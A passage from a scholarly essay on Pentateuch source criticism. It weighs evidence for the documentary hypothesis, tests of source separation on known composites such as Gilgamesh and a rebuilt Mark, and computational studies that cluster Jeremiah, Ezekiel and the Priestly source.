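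Skinner still preferred the Hebrew, and his reasons are mostly good. YHWH is a proper name that a Hebrew scribe would not easily confuse with Elohim, whereas the Greek uses two ordinary nouns that a scribe could easily swap. The Greek manuscripts also disagree among themselves about most of the names. They all agree on just over eighty, and only five of these differ from the Hebrew. The Samaritans copied their own Pentateuch, and its divine names are nearly the same as those in the Jewish text. Skinner believed that the Samaritan version had existed since about 330 BCE, but most scholars now date it to the second century BCE, so it is evidence that the names were stable over a shorter period than he supposed.

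Hebrew scribes were able to preserve a pattern of divine names. Skinner cites Johannes Herrmann's study of Ezekiel, in which Herrmann found 217 examples of the double name "Lord YHWH", all but nine in one of three set uses. In Job, YHWH almost never appears in the poetic speeches but appears thirty times in the prose frame. The Greek translators blurred this distinction.

Skinner's reasoning is circular in one place, though. In Genesis 30:23, Joseph's mother Rachel explains his name by saying that Elohim has taken away her disgrace. In 30:24, she asks YHWH to add another son. The Septuagint and the Syriac version have "God" both times. Skinner keeps YHWH partly because double explanations elsewhere in Genesis come from two sources. But then the verse can't also serve as evidence for two sources. Without it, only three of his four pairs remain, and the chance of coincidence in the coin-tossing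 example rises to one in eight.

The divine names would still help identify the source even if the Hebrew were wrong in all sixty places. Suppose J always wrote YHWH, E always wrote Elohim, and three names in sixteen are now wrong. A single name would still favour one source over the other by 13 to 3, or about 4 to 1.

Earlier changes are a more serious worry. Skinner identifies a period between the seventh and fifth centuries BCE when editors had already combined J and E but the Temple authorities did not yet control the text, and he admits that the names could have become confused then. No manuscript survives from that period, and the Hebrew and Greek texts both descend from the text as it stood afterward, so comparing them can't reveal any changes made then. Baden, replying to readers' comments on his article, argues that plot is safer evidence because small copying errors seldom affect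 a story's main claims.

### Reasons to tell a story twice

Cassuto thought the repetitions in the Pentateuch were deliberate and went back to its original composition. In Gottlieb's outline, Cassuto traces the two creation stories to two kinds of tradition, one from thinkers and one from popular tales. He holds that the author of Genesis used the first to teach that one God made the whole world and the second for its moral lesson.

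Cassuto explained the divine names by meaning. YHWH is the personal God of Israel, so the name suits Israelite subjects and God's close dealings with people. Elohim suits the creator of the universe and stories about foreigners. This fits the first chapter of Genesis very well. It is less convincing at Beersheba, where the foreigner Abimelech says Elohim to Abraham and YHWH to Isaac. Cassuto's explanation was that Abimelech says Elohim because he is a foreigner and YHWH because he is referring to the God of Israel. Both descriptions apply to both scenes, so the rule could have explained either name in either scene. An unlimited redactor has the same weakness as an explanation.

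In *The Making of the Pentateuch* (1987), the British scholar R. N. Whybray objected that the documentary hypothesis needs authors who avoided contradictions and repetitions, followed by editors who tolerated them. If editors could tolerate inconsistency, perhaps authors could too, and then there is little reason to divide the text. Whybray proposed that a single author wrote it in the sixth century BCE as a national history, using a mass of mostly recent material.

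Baden answers that the compiler had a different aim. Someone who wants to preserve four documents in chronological order will accept contradictions that none of their authors would have written. Baden denies that this standard of consistency is modern. He points out that Ruth and Esther read well as continuous stories, and that the rabbis and medieval Jewish commentators noticed nearly all the same problems in the Pentateuch. This is a good answer about editors, but it is less decisive about authors, because Ruth is a short story, and an author who compiled a long history from old traditions might have worked much like an editor.

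Cassuto accepted that the Pentateuch had sources. He believed its author drew on a large stock of Israelite traditions, much as Dante drew on classical and Christian writings for the *Divine Comedy*, and reworked them into a unity. On this view, the repetitions may well reflect different traditions, but critics can't recover the original wording by dividing up the text.

One critic of Cassuto's earlier work objected that the hypothesis rests on the combined strength of its evidence. Cassuto replied that adding any number of zeros still gives zero. His reply works only if each kind of evidence is worth nothing, and finding another possible explanation for a feature doesn't make it worthless. The five kinds he discussed were names, language, contradictions, repetitions and composite passages. If each were 1.5 times as likely with separate documents as with a single author, and all five were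 independent, together they would favour separate documents by about 7.6 to 1. Here too, critics have not shown that the kinds of evidence for J and E are independent.

### Documents, fragments or supplements

Even if several people wrote the Pentateuch, they need not have written separate books. Someone may have assembled it from many shorter texts (the fragmentary hypothesis), or later writers may have expanded one base text (the supplementary hypothesis). Doublets fit both hypotheses, because the second version of a story could have come from another short text or from a later writer trying to improve on the first.

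E is the source most vulnerable to these alternatives. Rudolph and Volz (1933), in *Der Elohist als Erzähler* ("The Elohist as Narrator"), asked in their subtitle whether the idea was a wrong turn. According to teaching notes from IBRI, both had accepted the documentary hypothesis but came to believe that the Pentateuch contains no independent narratives from E. Other IBRI notes quote the German scholar Georg Fohrer, who explains that they saw only expansions of existing material. Fohrer found it understandable that they went so far. E survives only in pieces, which could equally be additions to J.

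Genesis 20 shows how hard it is to tell a supplement from an independent source. Abraham calls Sarah his sister in verse 2 but gives his reason only in verse 11. John Van Seters, a leading advocate of supplements, argued that the writer knew the story in chapter 12 and expected readers to know it too. Abraham's claim that Sarah really is his half-sister would then be an attempt to excuse his earlier lie. Under the documentary hypothesis, E's author told a similar story in a different way. The name Elohim fits both explanations, since a writer expanding J could have used it as easily as one who had never read J.

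Critics have treated E as a northern document, but Hong (2013), in *Abraham, Genesis 20–22, and the Northern Elohist*, finds that none of the arguments for this apply directly to its Abraham stories. He thinks these stories more likely come from the south. If so, E's Abraham and Jacob stories may not come from one source.

Doubts about J came later and have more to do with continuity. In 1977 Rolf Rendtorff argued that large blocks of the Pentateuch, such as the stories of the patriarchs, had grown separately before anyone joined them. His student Erhard Blum developed the idea, proposing that a Deuteronomic writer and then a Priestly writer joined and expanded the blocks. Schmid explains that European scholars who reject J still regard the J passages in Genesis as well connected with one another, and those in the story of Moses as well. They doubt that one continuous work ran through both,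 because it is unclear whether anything besides P originally linked the end of Genesis to the beginning of Exodus.

Twentieth-century scholars had a reason to expect continuous sources. Gerhard von Rad thought that Deuteronomy 26:5–9, a short summary of Israel's history from its wandering ancestor to the promised land, was a very old creed that later writers had built on, but scholars now consider it late. Blum also objects to treating the divine names as interchangeable. YHWH is a name, while Elohim is a general word for a divine being, so one author could easily use both, as P does in Genesis 17:1–3.

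Baden, Schwartz and Jeffrey Stackert reply that the plot itself requires separate documents. Schwartz calls the combined story of the plague of blood in Exodus 7 "literary chaos" and argues that dividing it produces readable accounts. To defend E, Baden compares its gaps with those in Kirta, an epic poem from the ancient city of Ugarit. He and Stackert also argue that J, E and P have few precise verbal links, which suggests that their authors were largely unaware of one another.

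The two accounts of Jacob at Bethel test that last claim. In Genesis 28, Jacob sets up a stone pillar, pours oil on it and names the place. In Genesis 35:9–15, usually assigned to P, God appears to Jacob "again", and Jacob does the same things. Blum and Schmid conclude that P's author knew the older story and was correcting it. Baden instead assigns the pillar in 35:14 to E and the word "again" to the compiler, which removes the clearest links between P and the earlier chapter. Schmid objects that this leaves an odd sequence in E, in which Rebekah's nurse dies, the family buries her under an oak, and Jacob then sets up a pillar and pours oil on it with no appearance of God to prompt him. The usual division seems better here when judged by plot, the test Baden himself favours.

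Bible Odyssey's *What Is Source Criticism* dates the doubts about E to the 1970s and the European rejection of J to around 2000, although Volz and Rudolph had questioned E much earlier. In 2021 Schmid described three broad groups: traditional documentarians, newer documentarians around Baden, and scholars who credit much of the Pentateuch to scribes expanding existing texts. Most scholars sympathised with parts of more than one position. Schmid expected no early compromise on whether critics should separate the sources before considering their history. The balance may have shifted by 2026, but he noted that no biblical manuscripts survive from the biblical period, which is a reason to expect the argument to continue.

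### What each sign supports

The signs are better at showing that a text is composite than at showing how it came to be so.

| Sign | Is the text composite? | How many hands? | Which passage belongs to whom? | When did each write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine names | Yes, when combined with Exodus 6:3 | At least two | Useful before Exodus 3:15, but Elohim alone can't separate E from P | No evidence |
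| Contradictions in the plot | Strong evidence if they are numerous and dividing the text removes them | At least two | Strong where two nearly complete stories emerge, as in Genesis 37 | No evidence |
| Doublets | Moderate evidence | No reliable number | Weak without names or plot | Relative order, if one version corrects the other |
| Style and vocabulary | Strong evidence for P and D | Enough to set P and D apart | Good for P and D, poor for J against E | A rough period at best, from the history of Hebrew |

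The safest conclusion is that the text had at least two writers. Skinner bases this on the conflict between Exodus 6:3 and the scenes in which the patriarchs already use the name YHWH, so it doesn't require a word list or a complete division of the text into sources.

Establishing the exact number of writers is much harder than showing that there were at least two. J contains two of the stories about a wife passed off as a sister, so Skinner inferred two layers within J. Wellhausen supposed that J and E each went through several editions before anyone combined them, and Gunkel thought of them as schools of storytellers. The count depends on how much variation a critic will accept in a single source.

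Dating the sources requires evidence beyond divine names, doublets and style. Baden thinks the documents themselves establish nothing about their order except that D came after J and E. He writes that the literary evidence for separating J and P would be the same even if J dated from the tenth century BCE and P from the Middle Ages.

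## Testing source separation on texts whose sources are known

J and E are lost, so a critic who divides Genesis wrongly may never find out. A better test uses a known composite, a mixed text whose sources can be checked independently. Dershowitz, Akiva and colleagues (2015) explain in *Computerized Source Criticism of Biblical Texts* that anyone can find some differences and some similarities between two passages. The differences are convincing evidence of separate sources only if differences of the same type correctly divide a text whose sources are known.

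### Ancient books with surviving sources

Opponents of the documentary hypothesis used to object that nobody in the ancient world made books by combining sources, and Friedman recalls that they mocked the critics' Torah as a "crazy patchwork". In 1890 George Foot Moore, an American scholar, answered them by pointing to the Diatessaron, a single life of Jesus that the theologian Tatian compiled from the four gospels around 170 CE. The gospels survive, so Moore could trace each piece to its source.

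Moore's example shows that at least one ancient editor worked this way. It doesn't show whether a critic could separate Tatian's sources without having the gospels. John would probably be the easiest to separate, because Matthew, Mark and Luke share so much of their wording.

Other scholars dismissed the Diatessaron as too late to be relevant, so Jeffrey Tigay looked for older cases, which he and four colleagues presented in *Empirical Models for Biblical Criticism* (1985). In *Empirical Models Challenging Biblical Criticism* (2016), Person and Rezetko collected further cases and drew more pessimistic conclusions.

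One of Tigay's cases is the Samaritan version of the Pentateuch. Where Deuteronomy retells an event from Exodus or Numbers, the Samaritan text often adds Deuteronomy's wording to the earlier book. In Exodus 18, for instance, it includes Moses' account from Deuteronomy 1 of how he appointed judges. A critic could suspect some of these additions because the same sentences appear later. But other changes that bring passages into agreement leave no trace in the text itself. Bénédicte Lemmelijn, a contributor to Person and Rezetko, finds such changes in the Exodus plague story, and she can detect them only because the manuscripts differ.

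The Epic of Gilgamesh, a Babylonian poem about a king of Uruk and his friend Enkidu, provides one clear failure and one partial success for source separation. Some of its sources survive as separate Sumerian tales, and Sara Milstein, in the same volume, traces two of them. In one, Gilgamesh and Enkidu kill Huwawa, the guardian of the Cedar Forest. The Babylonian poets rewrote this tale so thoroughly that none of its lines corresponds directly to a line of the epic. They made Enkidu Gilgamesh's equal instead of his servant and expanded sixty lines of preparation for the journey to about three hundred. Tigay conceded that even the most skilled critics could not have reconstructed the epic's sources as they really were.

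In the other tale, Enkidu goes down to the netherworld. Its second half reappears about a thousand years later as Tablet XII, the last in the epic, translated so closely that Milstein can match the two almost line by line. Enkidu, who died earlier in the epic, is alive in this tablet and is a servant again. In 1898, before anyone had unearthed the Sumerian tales, Morris Jastrow recognised the tablet as an addition. But he could not have recovered the first 171 lines of the tale, because the epic leaves them out.

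Chronicles has the same problem on a larger scale. It retells Samuel and Kings but leaves out David's adultery with Bathsheba, and no study of its style could recover that story. The known answer may also be less certain than it looks. Most scholars think Chronicles is a rewriting of Samuel and Kings, but Person compares 2 Samuel 7 with 1 Chronicles 17 and argues that both draw on a wider tradition that neither preserves in full. If he is right, a difference between Samuel and Chronicles is not necessarily a change made in Chronicles.

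### Rebuilding Mark

Joseph Weaks, also writing in Person and Rezetko, tested how well scholars can rebuild a lost source. Most New Testament scholars believe that Matthew and Luke both used Mark. Many think they also used a lost text called Q, which scholars reconstruct from material that Matthew and Luke share but Mark lacks. Weaks pretended that Mark was lost too, rebuilt it from Matthew and Luke, and compared the result with the real gospel. To make the test as easy as he could, where only one of the two gospels kept Mark's wording, he chose that wording whenever a normal reconstruction might have done so.

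Even so, the rebuilt text has 5,754 words, against 11,105 in Mark. It preserves Mark's style even less well than its length. Mark is famous for the word "immediately" (*euthys*), which occurs 3.62 times per thousand words in the real gospel and 0.70 times in the rebuilt one. The ending also differs, because the women in Mark flee from Jesus' tomb and tell nobody, while in the rebuilt version they bring the news to the disciples.

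The reconstruction also has more verbs in the aorist, a Greek past tense, than any of the three Gospels, with 120 per thousand words compared with 101 in Mark and 107 in both Matthew and Luke. A scholar who had only the rebuilt text would probably take this high rate for a signature of the lost source. Speech also survived much better than narrative, so Q may look like a collection of sayings partly because of how scholars rebuild it.

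### When critics were right

Pakkala (2017), in *Empirical Models and Biblical Criticism*, replies to Person and Rezetko that critics have sometimes identified an addition before any manuscript confirmed it. In the nineteenth century, Wellhausen argued that an editor had added the passage in Judges 6 where a prophet rebukes the Israelites. In 1912, Carl Steuernagel concluded the same about 2 Samuel 5:4–5, which gives David's age and the length of his reign. Both passages are missing from manuscripts later found among the Dead Sea Scrolls.

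These were real predictions, because neither critic could have seen the manuscripts. But two correct predictions aren't enough to calculate a success rate, which would require counting all the additions critics have proposed where an older manuscript survives, including the wrong ones. Pakkala himself accepts that small additions are hard to find and that some texts have too chaotic a history to reconstruct.

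A critic's chances of separating the sources depend mostly on how the editor worked. Tigay distinguished editors who were very deferential to their sources from editors who rewrote them to read more smoothly. He thought the many inconsistencies in the Torah put its editors mostly in the deferential group. This is reasonable for the rough passages, but the smooth ones are no evidence either way, because a thorough rewriting would leave no inconsistencies. Person and Rezetko add that the usual signs of editing also occur in works by a single writer. For example, critics often take a repeated phrase that picks up the story after a digression to mark an insertion, but a single writer may repeat a phrase in the same way.

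### A hundred shuffled chapters

Few ancient composite texts have surviving sources, but researchers can make their own composites from texts whose sources are known. In *Unsupervised Decomposition of a Document into Authorial Components*, Koppel, Akiva and colleagues (2011) mixed the 52 chapters of Jeremiah with the 48 of Ezekiel, in Hebrew, and had a program sort them into two groups without any labelled samples of either author's writing. Both books are prophecy from roughly the same time, and many scholars credit each mainly to one author.

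The obvious approach failed to separate the two books. The program counted how often each word appeared in each chapter, measured how similar every pair of chapters was, and put similar chapters together in two groups. The score is the share of each book's chapters that ended up in the right group, averaged over the two books. The groups had no labels, so the researchers matched them to the books in whichever way scored higher, which means the score cannot fall below 50%. The program scored 51.5%. Using only 223 words that are common throughout the Bible did not help.

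In *Exploiting Synonym Choice to Identify Discrete Components of a Document*, Akiva, Dershowitz and Koppel explain that grouping text by its ordinary words tends to sort it by topic. A chapter about a siege resembles other chapters about sieges, whoever wrote them. They therefore look only at how writers choose within synonym sets, which are groups of words with roughly the same meaning. If one author writes of a "big" house and another of a "large" one, the difference reflects their habits rather than the subject.

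To find synonym sets, Koppel and colleagues used the King James Bible, whose translators almost always gave Hebrew synonyms the same English word. They also used a concordance that lists each sense of a Hebrew root separately. After removing false matches by hand, they had 529 sets containing 1,595 words. Most sets contain two words, but the one for "fear" has seven.

The program then turned each chapter into a list of numbers, one for every synonym. A word gets 1 if it is the only member of its set in the chapter, ½ if one other member also occurs, and so on. It gets 0 if it is absent. The standard way to compare two such lists is the cosine:

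cosine(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² × √Σᵢ yᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers for word i in the two chapters. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

The cosine has a flaw for this purpose. If one chapter mentions planting and the other doesn't, the cosine falls, even though the chapters merely have different subjects. Koppel and colleagues therefore ignore every set that is missing from either chapter. Suppose two chapters contain these words:

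| Meaning | Chapter 1 | Chapter 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | *pe'ah* | *pe'ah* | Same choice |
| Offering | *minhah* | *terumah* | Different choice |
| Plant | *nata* | Neither word | Ignored |

With all three sets, the cosine is 1 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.41. Without the set for "plant", it is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.50, which matches the chapters agreeing in one case out of two. If chapter 1 also used words from ten more sets that chapter 2 never touches, the ordinary cosine would drop to about 0.20, while the adjusted one would stay at 0.50.

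The program grouped 91 of the 100 chapters correctly with this adjusted measure. It found, for example, that *pe'ah*, *minhah* and *nata* tend to occur in the same chapters, which come from Jeremiah, while their alternatives occur together in Ezekiel.

The program next set aside the doubtful chapters. It averaged the chapters in each group and kept a chapter only if its similarity to its own group's average was above 0.71 and exceeded its similarity to the other group's average by more than 0.1. It also dropped the synonym sets that did not help distinguish the groups. It then regrouped the remaining chapters and repeated the process until nothing changed. This left 74 chapters, of which only two were in the wrong group, both Ezekiel chapters placed with Jeremiah.

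Finally, the program used these 74 chapters to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which source a text most resembles. The labels came from the program's own grouping, which had put two of the chapters in the wrong group. The classifier used only the 223 common words that had been useless earlier, and it placed 99 of the 100 chapters correctly, including the two that were mislabelled in training.

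Synonyms are reliable evidence but too rare to identify the source of every chapter. Common words appear throughout, but their use varies between chapters for many reasons, so the program needed examples to learn which differences distinguished the sources. Dershowitz and colleagues list the Hebrew words for "I" and "man" among the classifier's strongest signs of Ezekiel. God addresses Ezekiel as "son of man" throughout the book, which makes "man" a good signature of the book, but a stock phrase is weak evidence of the author's unconscious habits.

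The score of 99% also slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Koppel and colleagues had developed the method on these two books. They then tested it on other pairs, adding parts of Isaiah, parts of Job, and Proverbs. The method scored between 94% and 99% on the three pairs of prophetic books, and it made no mistakes on five of the six pairs that combined prophecy with Job or Proverbs. But simple counts of common words also did quite well on those mixed pairs, so success on texts from different genres is weak evidence that a method can recognise an author.

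### Alternating blocks of verses

Whole chapters are an easy case because each comes from a single book. For a harder test, the researchers combined Jeremiah and Ezekiel into a book called Jer-iel. They took a random number of verses, up to 100, from the start of Jeremiah, then a random number from Ezekiel, and kept alternating until one book ran out. In the 2011 version of the test, the program could leave a verse unassigned. It assigned 2,178 of the 2,637 verses and got 14 of them wrong. Most of the 459 unassigned verses were near a switch between the two books.

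Dershowitz and colleagues had the program assign every verse to a source. The program cut the combined book into segments of forty verses, about 30% of which contained material from both prophets. It grouped the segments by synonym choice, trained a classifier on the clearest ones, and applied the classifier to single verses. Many verses are too short to classify on their own, so the program used the nearest confident verses on either side. If both belonged to the same source, it assigned the doubtful verses between them to that source too. If they belonged to different sources, it placed the boundary where the two sides would differ most.

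The program placed 96% of the verses correctly for Jeremiah and Ezekiel, 88% for Isaiah and Ezekiel, and 83% for Isaiah and Jeremiah. When the researchers combined each prophet with Job, it scored between 89% and 95%. The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that assigned every verse to Jeremiah would score about 68%. The researchers used only the first 33 chapters of Isaiah, which have about half as many verses as Jeremiah.

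The blocks in these tests are also long, averaging about fifty verses, whereas critics have to split a single verse to divide the sale of Joseph between J and E. Koppel and colleagues report that the results barely changed as long as the maximum block length was at least sixty verses, but they give no figures for shorter blocks. A program that relies on neighbouring verses would probably miss an insertion of one or two verses. Nobody had edited Jer-iel to make it read smoothly, so it resembles the work of Baden's compiler, and the test reveals little about a text as heavily rewritten as the Huwawa story.

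### Author, topic or style?

Daks and Clark (2016), in *Unsupervised Authorial Clustering Based on Syntactic Structure*, doubt that the groups correspond to authors, though they do not dispute the high scores. Modern scholars widely believe that several people wrote each of the two prophetic books. If so, the program did not separate one author from another, and the groups may reflect common topics or a shared style.

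Daks and Clark tried separating sources by grammar. They replaced every word with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five parts, such as adjective, noun, verb. They reasoned that a writer can imitate someone else's vocabulary more easily than the unconscious patterns of their sentences. The method averaged 94.5% on pairs of *New York Times* columnists. On *Sanditon*, a novel that Jane Austen left unfinished and an anonymous admirer completed in her style, it made only two errors in telling Austen's 11 chapters from the admirer's 19.

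On Jeremiah and Ezekiel, the better method depended on how many authors the researchers assumed:

| Division | Text | Words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremiah and Ezekiel | English | 99.0% | 54.7% |
| Ezekiel 1–39 and Ezekiel 40–48 | Hebrew | 76.3% | 93.6% |
| Two main authors of Jeremiah | Hebrew | 74.9% | 94.5% |
| All four authors | Hebrew | 47.9% | 87.5% |

Some of the failure in the top row may be due to translation, but grammar still scored only 62.5% on the Hebrew text.

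The reversal does not prove that grammar identifies authors. The four authors are a theory of biblical critics, so the text is not a known composite. Ezekiel 40–48 also describes a vision of a future temple, with many measurements and regulations. Such material has its own sentence patterns, so the program may have detected a change of genre rather than a change of author.

Daks and Clark found a similar gap in campaign speeches from 2008. They separated Barack Obama's speeches from John McCain's with a score of 95.3% using words, but only 74.2% using grammar. They suggest that grammar did worse because each candidate had several speechwriters. This is plausible, but they could not test it because there is no public record of who wrote which speech.

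The experiment shows that the same chapters can be divided in more than one way, and that the choice of features affects which division a program finds. A change of author often comes with a change of topic, genre or date, and any of these can produce a neat division. Dershowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their division of the Pentateuch corresponds to a considerable extent with the difference between law and narrative. Comparing choices between synonyms reduces the influence of topic, but genre can still affect the result, since the same person might write "purchase" in a contract and "buy" in a letter.

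A good test would include one author writing on different subjects and different authors writing on the same subject. If the program splits the single author's work by subject, its success on other texts may have little to do with authorship. Tests on datasets need the same check, because a classifier that can tell legal contracts from recipes may be responding only to their subject.

### How much help the program had

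The researchers gave the program no labelled examples, which makes its scores more impressive, but they helped it in other ways. They chose long books that, in their view, most scholars assign to one main author each. They also had a very consistent translation and a concordance that distinguishes the senses of Hebrew words, tools that few other texts have, and they corrected the synonym sets by hand.

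The most important help the researchers gave the program was the number of sources. They set it to make two groups, and it would have made two even if one person had written everything. With three authors, it would have had to put two of them together or split one up. Koppel and colleagues describe finding the correct number as "the real challenge" and leave it for future work. Daks and Clark warn that this kind of grouping performs poorly when the assumed number of authors is wrong.

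The number of sources in the Pentateuch is one of the main points in dispute. A useful control would be to run the program on a book by one author and see how convincing a false division it produces. Neither Koppel and colleagues nor Dershowitz and colleagues report such a test.

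## What computer analysis finds in the Pentateuch

Because scholars disagree about how many sources the Pentateuch has, Dershowitz and colleagues began with the one division that most of them accept, between P and non-P. They had their program sort Genesis to Numbers, without the poems, into two groups. The steps were the same as for Jer-iel, except that the program started with whole chapters. Adding Deuteronomy barely changed the accuracy.

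### Agreement on P

The clearest chapters formed two groups, one of 53 and one of 37. The larger group has most of Leviticus, much of Numbers and many of the Exodus chapters about the tabernacle, Israel's portable shrine, so it corresponds roughly to P. The smaller group corresponds to non-P, and 24 of its chapters come from Genesis. Some differences between the groups have no obvious connection with ritual. For example, *beged*, a word for "clothes", appears in 19% of the P chapters and 3% of the non-P chapters, while *simlah*, which also means "clothes", appears in 19% of the non-P chapters and none of the P chapters.

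Dershowitz and colleagues compared the finished division with one that the German scholar Theodor Nöldeke published in 1869. The two agree on 86.6% of the verses. On the verses where Nöldeke, Samuel Driver and Friedman all agree, the program matched them 91.4% of the time. This figure leaves out the disputed verses, which are probably harder. But Nöldeke also sometimes differed from other scholars. He gave Exodus 17 to P, while the program and nearly all later scholars give most of it to non-P. Without the rule that settles doubtful verses by their neighbours, the program's 91.4% falls to 85.2%.

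These percentages measure agreement with scholars, not accuracy, because nobody has an independent copy of P. The agreement is still impressive, since the program had no access to the scholars' division. But it is not fully independent evidence, because scholars also relied on P's vocabulary and may have responded to the same differences as the program.

Koppel and colleagues first announced the result in 2011, in one paragraph about future work. They wrote that the program had largely reproduced "several centuries of painstaking manual labor". *Biblical scholarship at the ACL* (2011), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, noted that the Associated Press built its story around this paragraph and left out the experiments on Jeremiah and Ezekiel.

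### The mistake about Genesis 1

The program's most obvious error was putting the seven-day creation story in non-P, when almost all scholars assign it to P. The classifier gave individual words weights, positive for P and negative for non-P, and these weights explain most of the error.

| Word | Share of words in the P chapters | Share of words in the non-P chapters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hakkohen*, "the priest" | 0.64% | 0.00% | +8.9 |
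| YHWH | 1.76% | 1.04% | +8.3 |
| *vaydabber*, "and he spoke" | 0.33% | 0.07% | +3.8 |
| Elohim | 0.01% | 0.46% | −4.8 |
| *vayyomer*, "and he said" | 0.20% | 1.70% | −16.1 |

Genesis 1 uses Elohim throughout. P avoids the name YHWH until God reveals it in Exodus 6, but the classifier had no information about that scene. It also couldn't have learned P's earlier habit from its examples, because the earliest of the 53 chapters in the P group is Exodus 16. In those chapters P almost always calls God YHWH, so the classifier treated Elohim as a sign of non-P.

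The verb for speech caused a similar problem. P usually uses "spoke" rather than "said", but mostly when the speaker is addressing someone. In Genesis 1, God says "Let there be light" and addresses no one. The program counted words without regard to grammar, so it could not distinguish the two uses.

Dershowitz and colleagues also mention the possibility that the parts of Genesis 1 where God creates by speaking are older than P, as some scholars believe. The program's result only weakly supports this, because it also assigned the genealogy in Genesis 5 and the covenant in Genesis 17 to non-P. Genesis 5 was even among the chapters used to train the classifier to recognise non-P. In Genesis 9, the program found a change of source at verse 18, as many scholars do, but it reversed their P and non-P labels.

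Dershowitz and colleagues report that the synonym set of divine names rarely affects the results outside Genesis 1. This is plausible for the grouping by synonyms, where the divine names are one of more than 500 sets. It is less plausible for the classifier, where YHWH has the second-highest weight in favour of P, after "the priest".

### Law, narrative and a mixed remainder

Most of P is law and ritual, while much of non-P is narrative, so a program that sorted the text by genre would often agree with scholars. Joshua Berman, in *Computer Confirmation of “P”*, examined the data behind the 2011 announcement and found that the program did well on priestly law but badly on priestly narrative. It identified only 38 of the 253 verses that critics assign to P in Genesis, and 5 of the 80 verses of priestly narrative in Exodus. Genesis has 1,533 verses, so a program that labelled them all non-P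 would agree with the critics on about 83% of the book. The division published in 2015 appears to do somewhat better, since it assigns all of Genesis 23 and most of Genesis 36 to P.

Berman takes the poor results as support for scholars who doubt that P ever had a continuous narrative. But the program failed to assign Genesis 1 and 17 to P, and those are two of the chapters that scholars most confidently place there. It had been trained on P chapters that are mostly about law and ritual, so it would probably have missed P's stories even if scholars have identified them correctly.

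Genre cannot explain everything the program found. In Numbers 14, the Israelites rebel after their spies return from Canaan. The program gave the conversation between Moses and God in verses 11–24 to non-P and the speech to Moses and Aaron that follows to P, almost as scholars do, even though both passages are speeches in the same story. In Numbers 16, about the rebel Korah, the program gave verses 1–11 and 16–25 to P and verses 12–15 and 26–30 to non-P without help from neighbouring verses, which is close to the usual division. However, Dershowitz and colleagues chose these examples themselves. Separate scores for law and narrative would be a better test, but they do not report any.

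Berman's other objection is that Jeremiah and Ezekiel are two whole books, while non-P is a collection of material from many writers. He proposes mixing all of Jeremiah with scattered verses from several other books and seeing whether the program can recover Jeremiah. Koppel agreed that the existing tests are only a weak indicator for the Pentateuch. Bühler, Yoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stylistic Uniqueness of the Priestly Source in Genesis and Exodus*, also describe non-P as the work of different writers, and conclude that its characteristic words mainly show what P lacks. A program can still find P if it stands out against this varied background, but the mixture is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to find J and E within it.

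### Other searches for P

Later studies used different features and stricter statistics. Yoffe, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *A Statistical Exploration of Text Partition Into Constituents*, analysed Genesis and Exodus separately. They counted either words or grammatical categories in each verse and its neighbours, then used a standard clustering program to sort the verses into two groups. They tried many settings and kept those that best matched scholars' division of the text into P and non-P. Their score averages the percentage of P verses and the percentage of non-P verses placed in the right group, so labelling every verse non-P would score only 50%. With word counts, the score was about 73% for Genesis and 89% for Exodus.

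To test how easily such agreement could arise by chance, the researchers compared the real division with false ones. They made these by shifting the verse labels along the text, which kept the labels in blocks, as they are in real sources. Shuffling the labels of single verses would have broken up the blocks and made the test too lenient. If six verses have the labels PPPNNN, with N for non-P, moving each label one place along and the last to the front gives NPPPNN. The researchers chose the best settings afresh for every shift, so the false divisions had the same advantage as the real one. The false divisions did as well as the real one about 8% of the time in Genesis and 6% in Exodus. The researchers call the results statistically significant, but neither meets the usual 5% threshold, although the test was strict.

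The high score in Exodus also depends heavily on two blocks of P, 243 and 214 verses long. When the researchers removed the larger blocks, agreement fell. They concluded that the program was responding to the subject matter of these blocks, mostly the building of the tabernacle, rather than to a style found throughout P.

Bühler and colleagues, who examine the same results as biblical scholars, treated Genesis and Exodus separately because the program's results matched scholars' more closely that way. They found that P is distinguished by genealogies, numbers and covenants in Genesis, and by commands and ritual language in Exodus. A classifier trained to recognize P in one book may therefore fail on the other, as happened with Genesis 1. In the 2023 analysis of Genesis alone, Elohim is among P's characteristic words.

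These word lists need some caution because Bühler and colleagues later published a correction saying that four of their figures showed the features of the scholars' division instead of the program's. They also explained that the program had wrongly assigned part of the garden of Eden story to P because it treated the name Adam as a sign of P.

Yoffe, Segev and Sober (2025), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Formulaic Clusters in Textual Data*, avoided choosing any markers in advance. They reduced the text to grammatical forms and counted every sequence of one to five words, in overlapping passages of 2 to 28 verses. In some runs they kept only the most frequent sequences. For each passage and each group, the program calculated

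log P(passage | group) = constant + Σⱼ xⱼ log pⱼ

where xⱼ is how often sequence j occurs in the passage and pⱼ is its share of all the sequences in the group. The constant is the same for both groups. If a sequence makes up 2% of one group and 0.5% of the other, each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the first group by four. The program searched for the grouping that made all the passages as probable as possible.

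The researchers ran this method on three books with hundreds of settings and compared it with the 2023 clustering program. On their scale, 50% means no relation to the scholars' division and 100% means a perfect match. The last two columns give the number of settings that scored between 85% and 95%.

| Book | Division | New method | Older clustering program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Genealogical lists and narrative | 94 of 235 (40%) | 30 of 206 (15%) |
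| Exodus | P and non-P | 153 of 225 (68%) | 74 of 247 (30%) |
| Leviticus | P and the Holiness Code | 112 of 246 (46%) | 65 of 218 (30%) |

Reporting all the settings is more informative than reporting only the best one, because someone studying a text without an agreed division would not know which setting to trust. The Genesis test concerns genre rather than authorship. Leviticus is more interesting because both sides are priestly and largely legal, though many scholars distinguish the Holiness Code from the rest of P. But the Code is a single block, chapters 17–26, so the program may have detected a change of subject between the two halves of the book.

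In *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis*, Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues (2024) gave their program 50 labelled chapters as examples. Scholars assign these chapters with some confidence to D, to P, or to the Deuteronomistic History, an account of Israel that runs from Joshua to Kings and has much in common with Deuteronomy. The researchers replaced the names of people, places and nations with codes so that two chapters would not match merely because both mentioned Moses.

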